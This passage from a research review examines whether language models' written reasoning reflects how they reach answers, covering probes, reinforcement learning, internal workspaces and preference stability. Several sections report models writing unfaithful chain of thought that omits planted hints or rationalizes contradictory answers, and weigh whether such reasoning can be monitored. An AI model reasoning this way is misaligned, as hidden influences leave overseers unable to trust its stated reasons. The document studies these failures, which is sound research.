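Zaman and Srivastava's evidence about influence is stronger. A hint can affect the answer directly, because the model can still attend to it when answering, or indirectly, by changing the reasoning. In principle, a researcher can separate these effects by taking reasoning that the model wrote after seeing the hint and placing it after the same question without the hint. If the answer still moves towards the hinted option, the reasoning must have carried the influence. Using this type of analysis, they found that reasoning can transmit part of a hint's effect without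 mentioning the hint.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues found something similar in two distilled models. The models' confidence in the hinted answer often rose during reasoning that did not acknowledge the hint, so the reasoning influenced the answer even though it was unfaithful. In the models trained by reinforcement learning, confidence was high from the start and stayed level, so the reasoning apparently did not influence the answer, even when it faithfully acknowledged the hint.

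*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* explains how a hint can influence a model's answer through written reasoning that never mentions the hint. A model makes many small choices as it reasons, such as which consideration to raise next, and a hint can bias these choices without making any single step look wrong. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) argues that written reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for a trustworthy interpretation of a model. That could be true even if the reasoning produces the answer, because reasoning that omits what biased it is a poor explanation of the answer.

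### Contradictions without hints

Planted hints are artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested for rationalization on ordinary questions. It used 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", so giving both the same answer would be a contradiction. Each model answered every question ten times, reasoning step by step before each answer.

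In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to say whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, in Argentina. It compared hemispheres and correctly answered no. When the researchers reversed the question, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and wrongly answered no again. It made this mistake in 126 of 200 runs.

The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and its errors matched a general tendency to answer either yes or no to questions of that type. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13.49 percent of pairs, and R1's rate was 0.37 percent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 1.84 percent, but with extended thinking it fell to 0.04 percent, or two pairs. Allowing it far more thinking raised the rate slightly, because the model began to make up reasons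 when answering questions it had previously declined to answer.

Arcuschin and colleagues concede that they have not established causation. Reversing a question might change which facts the model recalls, and those facts might lead it to a different answer, in which case the reasoning would have helped produce the answer. They think rationalization is more likely, partly because the model's internal state already contained some trace of the bias before the reasoning began.

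### How people explain their choices

People also misreport their reasons. In a 1977 paper, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which passers-by compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. Nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice. In later experiments on what Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues call choice blindness, people picked the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenter secretly handed them the other photograph. Most did not notice the switch, and many gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected.

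Psychologists don't conclude from such findings that people never deliberate. A juror may spend days weighing testimony and also be swayed, without knowing it, by the defendant's good looks. Her account of the verdict would be unfaithful, but her deliberation would still have produced it. Similarly, a model's failure to mention a hint does not show that its written reasoning had no effect on its answer.

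The comparison is limited because Nisbett and Wilson's participants explained their choices only after making them, whereas a model writes its reasoning before its answer, when the reasoning could still affect it. The closer parallel to choice blindness would be a model whose answer was already fixed before it wrote its reasons.

### Reading the answer before the reasoning

To look for an answer that the network has already settled on, researchers use a probe, a simple classifier that predicts something from the vectors inside the network. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, built probes for questions with two possible answers. They took the vector x at the last position before the reasoning starts, and compared its average over questions that the model went on to answer "yes" with its average over those it went on to answer "no":

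w = mean of x before "yes" − mean of x before "no"

The more closely the vector for a new question points in the direction of w, the more strongly the probe predicts "yes". The probe's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen "yes" question above a randomly chosen "no" question, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B, the largest of their five main models:

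| Task | Direct answers correct | Correct after reasoning | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judging social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Plausibility of sports statements | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The probe did best where reasoning made almost no difference and worst where it helped most. On logical deduction, the probes for the other four models scored only 0.69 to 0.78.

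An answer can be predictable before it is settled. Anyone can predict that a careful accountant will get 408 for 17 × 24, but she still has to work it out. Likewise, a probe may detect features of a question that will lead the reasoning to "yes". To test whether w has any effect, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of it to the model's vectors. This often flipped the answer, and did so more often than adding a vector of the same length in an unrelated direction. Some of the altered models' outputs included false facts that fit the new answer, such as a statement that Lionel Messi is a basketball player.

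But the researchers kept adding w at every token while the model wrote, so their experiment shows that w affects the answer but not whether the answer was fixed before the model began writing. In a reasoning model they also tested, neither w nor the unrelated vectors flipped many answers.

Other results from the same study suggest that the early answer is often provisional. Replacing the reasoning with dots left the answer unchanged at least 80 percent of the time in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, so the models usually did not need the text. But when the researchers substituted misleading reasoning, every model changed its answer on more than half of the anachronism questions, even though the probe had predicted the original answers almost perfectly. In that respect the early answer resembles a strong intuition in De Neys's model, which determines the answer unless something weakens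 it.

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied a different decision, whether a reasoning model will call an external tool. A probe could predict the decision with high confidence before the reasoning was complete, and in some cases before it had begun. Shifting the vectors in the relevant direction reversed the decision in 7 to 79 percent of examples, depending on the model and the test. The text that followed often gave reasons for the new decision rather than against it.

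### Easy and hard questions

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tracked the answer throughout the reasoning of two much larger models, R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. At each point they compared a probe's prediction, the answer the model gave when interrupted, and the judgment of a second language model that read only the text so far. If the probe and the interrupted model give the final answer well before the second model can find it in the text, the network has probably reached an answer that the text does not yet show.

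On MMLU exam questions, which mostly require recall, this was common from the start. When R1 was asked what "New World Order" meant, the probe was over 90 percent confident before the reasoning began. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Stopping R1 as soon as the probe was 95 percent confident cut its token use on MMLU by 68 percent and kept 97 percent of its performance.

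The results were different on graduate-level science questions, where the probe, the interrupted model and the reader all began near chance and improved together. The researchers compared how fast the probe and the reader gained accuracy. For R1, the two rates differed by 0.417 on MMLU but only 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS-120B, they differed by 0.435 and 0.227, so that model apparently still reached its answer to some of the hard questions early.

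These probes also provide evidence on whether words like "wait" and "aha" in a model's reasoning reflect what is happening inside it. On MMLU, R1 reconsidered, changed course or announced a realization in only 2 percent of steps when the probe's confidence stayed above 90 percent throughout, compared with 4.5 percent when the probe's confidence was lower. The words therefore seem to go with real uncertainty in the network. Boppana and colleagues could not show that the words cause or reflect a particular change of mind, because the probe's confidence did not consistently shift just before or just after them.

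A network does not need written reasoning for questions it can answer in one forward pass, but on harder questions some of the work has to happen while it writes. This contrast supports a reply to those who regard written reasoning as mere commentary. The research organization METR tested this reply in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B mathematics problems that they could not solve, along with clues to the answers. One clue gives the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a Latin phrase. A model has to count the phrase's 54 characters to get the answer, 4,056.

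METR first measured which clues each model could work out without written reasoning. It then examined 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not work out that way. It found only three runs in which a model plausibly neither showed the steps of its reasoning nor mentioned that it was using a clue, and it was unsure even about those.

This result depends on a lenient standard, under which reasoning passes if it mentions the clue or shows the main steps. A model that claimed to have seen the numbers in a dream would pass if it then worked through the calculation. Under a strict standard that requires reasoning to acknowledge the clue, models were unreliable even when the clue was complex. METR also had to use an unnatural prompt to get models to use the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them more than 85 percent of the time.

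The written reasoning must have mattered in these runs, because METR chose clues that the models could not use without it. Although the design did not rule it out, the models almost never worked through the clues in a private code that a reader could not follow. A second model, which saw the problem and the response but not the clue, detected 99.3 percent of the runs in which a model had used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8 percent of the others.

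### Training on the wrong mazes

A model can also learn to write text whose apparent meaning has nothing to do with its problem. In *Beyond Semantics*, researchers trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Some models learned from solutions alone. Others also learned to write a record of a search algorithm exploring the maze before giving the path. For one group of these, the researchers shuffled the records so that each maze was paired with a record from an unrelated one.

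| Training on 500,000 mazes | New mazes solved | Correct solutions with a valid search record |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 10.0% | (no record) |
| Solutions with correct records | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Solutions with shuffled records | 83.3% | 0% |

Further training with reinforcement learning raised the last model's score to 99.5 percent, but its records remained invalid. In a smaller experiment, shuffling only some of the records lowered accuracy, but accuracy recovered as the share of shuffled records grew. The researchers suggest that it matters more for the records to be consistent than correct.

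During training, a shuffled record contained no information about the maze it accompanied, so training would not have taught the model to include any in the records it wrote. Those records could have helped in two ways without being deliberation about the maze. They may have worked as filler, giving the model extra positions at which to compute. Or they may have helped mainly during training, in which case the model might do nearly as well without writing them.

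These models differ greatly from a language model doing algebra. They had a vocabulary of 944 tokens and no training on ordinary language, and the researchers had deliberately broken the connection between the records and the mazes. METR's models were trained on human writing, in which the steps of a calculation usually lead to its result. Still, the maze experiment shows that when a model answers better after writing, the improvement alone doesn't establish that the content of the writing was responsible. Lanham and colleagues' television problem is better evidence, because changing one percentage in the reasoning changed the answer.

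## Whether anything inside a model decides when to think longer

When written reasoning does produce the answer, something has to start it and determine how long it runs. In people, dual-process theorists attribute this to a switch that detects when a first answer may be wrong. A transformer might have such a switch inside the network, or something outside the network might control when the reasoning starts and stops.

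### Three possible controllers

The most familiar way to control how long a model thinks is an effort setting chosen by the user or developer. It roughly determines how much the model will write. Because the setting is chosen before the model produces a first answer, it can't depend on whether that answer shows signs of trouble.

Another possibility is a router, a program that sends some questions to a quick model and others to a slower one. IBM's SOFAI ("Slow and Fast AI") is an elaborate version, with the kind of design that Booch and colleagues wanted in 2020. Brodsky explains in *Can AI learn to second-guess itself?* that a fast solver, such as a language model, always answers first. A separate "metacognition" module then judges whether that answer is good enough, given the stakes. The module can return the answer with feedback for another try, or pass the problem to a slower solver that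 often uses symbolic rules. The module is a switch in the psychologists' sense because it responds to a first answer, but it is outside the language model, which is only one of the parts it controls. A simpler router that uses only the question is not a switch in this sense, because it has no first answer to evaluate.

The third possible controller is the model itself. At every point in its reasoning, the model assigns some probability to the marker that ends the reasoning and some to words like "wait" that continue it. If those probabilities depend on how well the reasoning is going, the model has at least a rudimentary way to control how long it reasons.

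Giving a network two separate pathways would not be enough to make it decide when to think longer. Anthony (2026), in *AI Mental Models*, trained a 635-parameter network to predict how people answer the 64 classic syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises such as "all A are B" and "no B are C". For each syllogism, the network predicts the share of people who choose each of eight conclusions or "no valid conclusion". One pathway, labeled intuition, had 165 parameters, and the other, labeled deliberation, had 470.

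On syllogisms left out of training, deliberation's predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.82, compared with 0.73 for intuition. Deliberation did better in all five rounds of testing (p = 0.01), and its largest gain was in predicting "no valid conclusion". But a plain network with one hidden layer reached 0.71, and deliberation's advantage over it was not statistically significant (p = 0.19).

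Anthony's network has a learned gate, but the gate only weights five small internal states within the deliberation pathway. Both pathways process every syllogism, so nothing in the network decides whether to deliberate. The deliberation pathway also never receives the result of the intuition pathway, so it has no first answer to check. In these respects the network resembles Sloman's two systems running side by side. A transformer, by contrast, has no separate pathway for deliberation, but training may have given it something that works as a switch for deliberation.

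### What reinforcement learning adds

The best-known sign that something inside a model may decide when to think longer comes from R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, one that has only learned to predict text. During training, R1-Zero began to re-evaluate its first approaches and write at greater length. Many researchers took this as evidence that reinforcement learning gives models new ways of reasoning, including self-reflection.

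Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested that belief by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then for that problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 1 percent chance of success on one attempt has a 92 percent chance of at least one success in 256. Suppose a base model solves problem A 10 percent of the time and problem B 2 percent of the time, and training raises its success rate on A to 60 percent but lowers its rate on B to zero. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 6 to 30 percent. But with 256 attempts, the base model almost always solves both problems, while the trained model solves only A.

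Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. These are their results for a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems that it had not seen in training:

| Reinforcement learning | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

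A base model solved 23 of 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23.

With that many attempts, a model could succeed by guessing. To check, the researchers read the base model's solutions to the hardest school word problems it had solved, and 24 of the 25 problems had at least one sound solution. The results were similar in programming, where guessing is almost impossible because a program must pass a set of tests.

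One of the base model's solutions bears directly on the question of a switch. The problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of a list of possessions. The model reached a negative number, wrote that this was impossible, and started again. It then arrived at "900 = 1924", recognized another error, tried a different approach and got the correct answer, 73. A model can therefore notice a contradiction and change course without any reinforcement learning, perhaps because it has read many solutions in which people do so. (The solution is worse than it looks. Its last lines contain two arithmetic slips of 100 each, which cancel out.)

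The evidence that training narrows the range of problems a model can solve is weaker than the evidence that it makes success more frequent. After 150 steps, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts had fallen by less than a point, and three of the six training algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared scored very slightly higher than the base model on the same problems. The loss became clear only with longer training. Yue and colleagues leave open whether training on a much larger scale would let a model solve problems that its base model cannot. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that reinforcement learning can achieve this if it follows a curriculum.

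Whether a model has a switch depends less on whether training adds new abilities than on whether it changes when the model uses the ones it has. Stanovich makes a similar distinction in people between the capacity to override a first answer and the inclination to do so. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts already has the capacity, so training that raises the rate to sixty in a hundred could largely be changing the inclination.

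### Learning when to check

Gandhi and colleagues (2025) identified four habits that expert human problem-solvers share with strong language models:

- verification, or checking a result against what the problem asks for
- backtracking, or abandoning an approach that is not working
- setting subgoals
- backward chaining, or working back from the goal to the starting point

The first two come closest to what a switch has to do. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, asked whether reinforcement learning teaches a model such habits or only when to use them. They built a hybrid of a base model and the reasoning model trained from it:

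1. They recorded the reasoning model's internal activity while it wrote, and sorted its sentences into between 5 and 15 categories according to that activity.
2. For each category, they looked for a direction in the base model's vectors that would make the base model write that kind of sentence when they added it.
3. They let the base model write the solution while the reasoning model read along. Wherever the two models predicted different next tokens, the researchers looked up which category was most active in the reasoning model and pushed the base model in the matching direction.

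They then measured how much of the gap between the two models the hybrid closed:

share recovered = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

For a 32-billion-parameter model trained only by reinforcement learning, accuracy on one set of competition problems was 61.1 percent for the base model, 81.8 percent for the hybrid and 95.8 percent for the reasoning model. The hybrid therefore recovered about 60 percent of the gap between the base and reasoning models. Across four such models and three sets of mathematics problems, it recovered about 76 percent on average, although the researchers steered only 5 to 12 percent of the tokens. Choosing the categories at random cut recovery from about 77 percent to between 20 and 28 percent in the two models they checked. Using random directions made the hybrid worse than the base model.

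Recovery averaged only 11 percent for four distilled models. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use what it can already do, whereas distillation also gives it new ways of reasoning. Yue and colleagues also found that a distilled model could solve problems that its base model could not, even with many attempts. Venhoff and colleagues concede that their method may be bad at finding the right directions for distilled models.

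Easy word problems somewhat inflate the 76 percent average. On the two harder sets, the hybrids for the two largest models recovered only 49 to 60 percent of the improvement. The split between "how" and "when" is also imperfect. The researchers chose the directions that best reproduced the reasoning model's next tokens, so the directions may carry some of its skill as well as its timing.

Even so, the experiment is good evidence that control is partly inside the model. The hybrid took its timing from the reasoning model's vectors, without an effort setting or router, and choosing the wrong kind of step at those moments lost most of the benefit. But this control repeatedly selects what kind of sentence comes next in a model that is already working through a problem, whereas dual-process theory needs a mechanism that starts deliberation.

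### Arguing in writing

If a model can choose when to object to its own reasoning, its text should contain more objections on harder problems. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in DeepSeek's R1 in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*. They collected the reasoning that R1, QwQ-32B and ordinary chat models built on the same base models wrote for 8,262 problems. They then used another language model to look for signs of conversation, such as asking and answering questions, changing perspective, disagreeing, and reconciling two views.

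R1's reasoning was about 35 percentage points more likely than its counterpart's to contain questions and answers, and 21 points more likely to contain changes of perspective. For QwQ-32B, the differences were 46 and 38 points. These figures are adjusted for the greater length of the reasoning models' texts. In one chemistry problem, R1's reasoning included the objection that a compound was "cyclohexa-1,3-diene, not benzene", while its counterpart went straight to a wrong answer. Such exchanges were more common in R1 on harder problems, whether difficulty was rated by another model or measured by how many ordinary models got the problem wrong.

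Kim and colleagues call this a "society of thought" because the text reads like a debate among people with different personalities and expertise. They take no position on whether the model is simulating a group or a single mind that argues with itself. The term describes the text, and a single set of weights generates all the voices in it.

To test whether the arguing helps, the researchers searched a distilled version of R1 for features (recurring components of its internal activity) associated with conversation. They chose one that is active when someone expresses surprise or realization with words like "Oh!" They then tested the model on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Adding the surprise feature to the model's internal activity at every token raised accuracy on 1,024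 problems from 27.1 to 54.8 percent. The model also checked its results about six more times per problem and backtracked more often.

Adding the feature can therefore make the model reconsider, but the model may not normally use this feature to do so. When the researchers pushed the feature in the opposite direction, accuracy fell only to 23.8 percent, so the unaltered model seems to have got little from it on this task. They also added the feature regardless of whether anything had gone wrong. The model could make good use of these extra chances to reconsider, but apparently did not reconsider often enough on its own. According to the researchers' statistical model, only about a fifth of the effect on accuracy came from the four habits that Gandhi and colleagues describe, so much of the improvement remains unexplained.

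Another experiment shows how a model might learn to interrupt itself. Kim and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter base model on Countdown, rewarding it for correct answers and for formatting its reasoning as required. Accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58 percent. At first the model tried combinations mechanically, but by step 120 it was writing remarks like "Again no luck" and suggesting negative numbers instead. Questions and disagreements became more common, though nothing rewarded them directly. Changes of perspective also increased until about step 160, then declined as the model learned to reach answers with fewer of them. We would expect this decline if the model changed course in response to difficulty and not merely as a style.

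The conversational style also helps at the start of training. Kim and colleagues first taught some copies of the model to imitate dialogues and others to imitate monologues, using the same problems and correct answers. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, the dialogue copies were right about 38 percent of the time and the monologue copies 28 percent. With a different 3-billion-parameter model, the figures after 150 steps were 40 and 18 percent. Copies of the first model that skipped the imitation stage eventually caught up with the dialogue group by developing the same conversational habits.

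### Signals of trouble inside the network

A switch to longer thinking also needs something to trigger it. The model that worked on the 900 residents had "900 = 1924" in its own text to respond to, but a person may doubt an answer before finding anything specific wrong with it. The closest equivalent in a model would be an internal state that accompanies unreliable answers and makes further checking more likely.

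In the probe experiments on R1, the probe's confidence in an answer varied with the difficulty of the question, and R1 reconsidered somewhat more often when the probe's confidence was low. Venhoff and colleagues also cite several attempts to connect internal states to behaviour. Troitskii and colleagues (2025) studied features that are active just before a model writes "wait" and found that they influence how the reasoning continues. Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained small probes to detect when a model's output was going off course, and used them to make the model go back. Li and colleagues (2025) controlled length directly by adjusting token probabilities to make the reasoning meet a target length.

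In the last two cases, researchers supplied the link between signal and response, so the results don't show that the model already had one. The features before "wait" are better evidence because they belong to the model's own processing. But it's still unclear whether they are activated by a doubtful answer, for example, or merely by a point in the text where people tend to write "wait".

### A workspace within the forward pass

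Anthropic researchers have looked for a more general division inside the company's Claude models. According to global workspace theory, an account of consciousness from neuroscience, the brain runs many specialized processes in parallel without our awareness. A small part of their output enters a shared workspace, where other processes can use it for speech, planning and deliberate reasoning. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) claims that part of a language model's internal activity plays a role similar to that of this workspace.

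They began with the fact that people can usually put conscious thoughts into words, and looked for internal states that a model is ready to put into words. Take a vector h at some layer and position, and change it very slightly. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final vectors at that position and at later ones, and so alters the probabilities of words. The researchers averaged these effects over positions in a thousand texts, which gave them a matrix J for each layer. They could then translate any vector from that layer into a ranked list of words:

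softmax(W · norm(Jh))

Here W is the matrix the model uses to turn its final vectors into scores for tokens, "norm" rescales the vector, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The words at the top of the list are those that h would make the model more likely to write, either at once or later, on average across many contexts. Gurnee and colleagues call this method the Jacobian lens, and they call the part of the model's activity that it picks out the J-space.

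The words often appear in neither the input nor the output. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of a question about how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" appears in the J-space before the model answers 8. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the pattern for "ant", the model answered 6. Replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency, so the model used the same internal representation for at least four kinds of question.

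At any moment the J-space contains at most a few dozen concepts, and it makes up under 10 percent of the model's internal activity. To see what depends on it, the researchers deleted its most active contents at every point in the text. The model could still write fluently, classify sentiment, answer multiple-choice questions and find facts in a passage about as well as before. But its success at multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero, and it became worse at summaries and rhyming poems than a much smaller, intact model.

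This is close to the effect of a memory load on people, which impairs their logical reasoning but spares their quick judgments. It is also better evidence for a counterpart to working memory than anything about the context window, which keeps every word and has room for thousands. Leibo and colleagues had to add a limited-capacity workspace to their account of people to explain the effects of memory load. The J-space suggests that a transformer may develop something similar on its own.

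But a model can use the J-space both when it answers directly and when it writes out its reasoning. The model gets from "spider" to 8 within a forward pass, without writing the intermediate step. If the J-space is where a model deliberates, then a direct answer can involve deliberation, and it is wrong to equate a forward pass with System 1. If it isn't, the experiments have found a working memory that both kinds of answer can use. In either case, written reasoning is not the only place where a model can do something like Type 2 processing.

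Whether the J-space is a place for reflection or storage depends on what it contains, and some of its contents look like assessments. When a model read code with a mistake that nobody had pointed out, "ERROR" appeared there. When the researchers told a model not to think about something, the forbidden concept often appeared anyway, along with "damn" and "failure". But "ERROR" is a judgment about someone else's work, and "damn" might be what the model associates with a story of failed self-control. To count as a switch, such a state would also have to change what the model does next. The swaps changed the model's answers but not how long it reasoned.

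Gurnee and colleagues qualify the comparison with the brain. In the theory, the workspace broadcasts through loops that return information to the processes it came from, but in a forward pass information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. They found some competition for places in the J-space but cannot say whether it resembles the sudden "ignition" with which information is supposed to enter the human workspace. They studied their own company's models, though they sought outside criticism. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) report in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the study was still changing, partly in response to their questions, while they discussed it with one of the researchers.

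The base model already had a J-space before it was trained as an assistant. That training changed the J-space's contents, so that the model's own reactions began to appear there. If a user mentions taking a dangerous dose of a medicine without realizing the danger, "WARNING" appears in the trained model's J-space while the model is still reading the message, but in the base model's only once it starts to reply. This fits Venhoff and colleagues' experiments, in which later training mostly put existing mechanisms to new use.

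### A comparison with De Neys's threshold

In De Neys's model, people begin to deliberate when their uncertainty between competing intuitions rises above a threshold, and stop when it falls back below. Following DeepSeek's method for R1, Kim and colleagues gave a model a tenth of its reward for putting its reasoning and answer between the correct markers, however easy the problem was. A model trained this way learns to start reasoning every time because its developers rewarded that format, not because its uncertainty has crossed a threshold.

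R1 doesn't follow the stopping rule well either. On exam questions that mostly required recall, it often went on writing after the probe could predict its answer with high confidence, and stopping it at that point barely reduced performance. The network contained the information needed for a threshold, but R1 made little use of it. In effect, the researchers applied De Neys's rule from outside, and it worked better than R1's own.

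The resemblance to human deliberation is closer between the start and end of the reasoning. R1 produces more back-and-forth argument on hard problems and reconsiders more when the probe's confidence is lower. These are only correlations, though. Harder problems also produce more mistakes and dead ends in the text, and a model could respond to those without any internal sense of doubt.

A direct test would change only a model's uncertainty. With the bat-and-ball problem, researchers could use the Jacobian lens to strengthen the pattern for "5" in a model that favored "10", before it wrote anything. De Neys's account predicts longer reasoning when the patterns for the two answers are about equally strong, and shorter reasoning when either is much stronger. If the length stayed the same, whatever lengthens the model's reasoning would be responding to the text rather than to a conflict between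 intuitions.

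## Whether the answer reached by reasoning is the model's considered one

When someone says "sorry, I spoke without thinking", she takes back her first remark, and we treat what she says after reflection as her considered view. A model's direct answer can also differ from the one it gives after reasoning, and the reasoned answer may likewise seem to be the model's considered view.

Even people do not always treat the answer they reach by reflection as their considered one. Oktar and Lombrozo (2022) argue in *Deciding to be authentic* that people favour intuition over deliberation when authenticity matters. In *You Should Really Think This Through*, they give the example of choosing a romantic partner. Most of a woman's friends would worry if she used a list of pros and cons to work out that she loved her fiancé.

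Reasoning doesn't by itself make an answer the model's considered one, because the same weights produce both direct and reasoned answers, and nothing built into the model gives later tokens priority over earlier ones. But we can still test whether a reasoned answer behaves as a considered one should, without assuming that the model has a separate faculty for deliberation. A considered answer should stay the same when the question is reworded or the model is sampled again. It should also withstand irrelevant pressure, change in response to good reasons, and agree with what the model later does. Either kind of answer could pass or fail these tests.

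### An invented example

In an invented example, a town can afford either a playground (option A) or longer library hours (option B), and someone asks a model which it prefers. The model picks the playground in 70 of 100 direct answers, but picks the library in 80 of 100 answers given after written reasoning. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) elicits models' preferences with a similar pair of prompts, one requesting only "A" or "B" and the other instructing the model to take its time and reason first.

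Chance doesn't explain the gap, because the margins of error are only about 9 and 8 percentage points. But the reasoned answers are not much more consistent than the direct ones. Two reasoned answers agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and two direct answers with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Even with reasoning, the model gives the opposite answer one time in five, and we would hesitate to say that a person who did the same had a considered view.

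A researcher should also check that the model gave its direct answers without reasoning first, because models may keep reasoning before they answer even with their thinking mode switched off. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) examines this problem.

### Rewording the question

The two percentages come from a single wording, which listed the playground first. If the researcher lists the library first and 70 percent of direct answers then favour the library, the model was picking whichever option came first and had no preference between the projects. If the reasoned answers stay near 80 percent for the library in both orders and in ten other wordings, that is some reason to take them more seriously.

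In real models, reasoning doesn't reliably make answers more stable. A 2025 paper by Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl had reported that an OpenAI reasoning model gave more utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas than GPT-4o, meaning that it more often approved of sacrificing one person to save five. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the test with other wordings. In the trolley dilemma, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to stop the trolley is to push someone in front of it. These are the shares of utilitarian answers from GPT-4o and from o3-mini, a reasoning model:

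| Dilemma and model | Original wording | "No or Yes" instead of "Yes or No" | Scenario described in full | "Is it morally permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley, GPT-4o | 14% | 14% | 100% | 99% |
| Trolley, o3-mini | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Footbridge, o3-mini | 2% | 2% | 71% | 53% |

The reasoning model was steadier on the trolley dilemma, but GPT-4o was steadier on the footbridge. Refusals account for much of the variation. With the original trolley wording, "Should I pull the lever?", GPT-4o refused or gave no clear answer 69 percent of the time, so its 14 percent rate of support for pulling the lever does not show a moral objection. The two models also have different weights, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

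Repeated samples also need to be spread over time. Himmelreich got 30 percent utilitarian answers to the original trolley question from GPT-4o. Nine days later, the same version of the model gave 14 percent with the same prompt.

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five models on 100 moral scenarios, three times in each reasoning setting, with each model's weights unchanged. Reasoning changed a model's majority verdict in only 1 to 9 percent of scenarios, but it changed the ethical theory the model named as its basis in 9 to 19 percent. Some of this is noise, because even within one setting a model's three verdicts differed in up to 7 percent of scenarios, and its three theory labels differed in 4 to 22 percent.

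On these questions, the direct and reasoned verdicts seldom conflict, so we rarely have to decide which is the model's considered one. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged only 33 tokens of reasoning per question, compared with 2,639 for Qwen3.5, so we can infer little from the stability of Claude's verdicts about what longer reasoning would do.

Madur also found that, on the 21 scenarios where the models' direct verdicts had differed, the models agreed more after reasoning. The average number of agreeing pairs rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten. Some increase was likely by chance alone, because these scenarios were selected for disagreement. Agreement across all 100 scenarios hardly changed, which suggests that reasoning created about as much disagreement on the other 79 as it removed on these 21.

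### A preselected product

The setting in which a model makes a choice can put pressure on it even when no one argues with it. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* tested this with nudges, which are small changes in how options appear that steer a choice without removing any of them. Each agent was a model that used a web browser to shop for a meal with friends. In each of six categories, such as milk and pasta, it chose which of two products it preferred.

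Some agents saw a neutral page. Others found one product already selected, or saw one marked as having the highest customer satisfaction. The researchers ran 3,600 agents, half with reasoning off and half with high effort. They used a larger and a smaller model from each of three companies: GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. These are the estimated chances that an agent chose the nudged product:

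| Condition | Reasoning off | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| No nudge | about 50% | about 50% |
| One product preselected | 92% | 86% |
| One product marked as most satisfying | 96% | 98% |

In each condition, each product was preselected for half of the agents. A figure of 86 percent therefore means that, on average, agents chose a product 86 percent of the time when it was preselected and 14 percent of the time when its rival was. Changing which product was preselected shifted the share of agents choosing it by 72 percentage points, so their choices did not reflect a considered preference for either product. The shift was 84 points without reasoning, so high reasoning effort reduced it by only 12 points.

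The averages don't show how much the models differed. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the preselected product 84 percent of the time without reasoning but only 48 percent with high effort, so its reasoned choices passed this particular test. In GPT-5.4-mini, high effort raised the share of choices that followed the satisfaction label from 91 to 99 percent.

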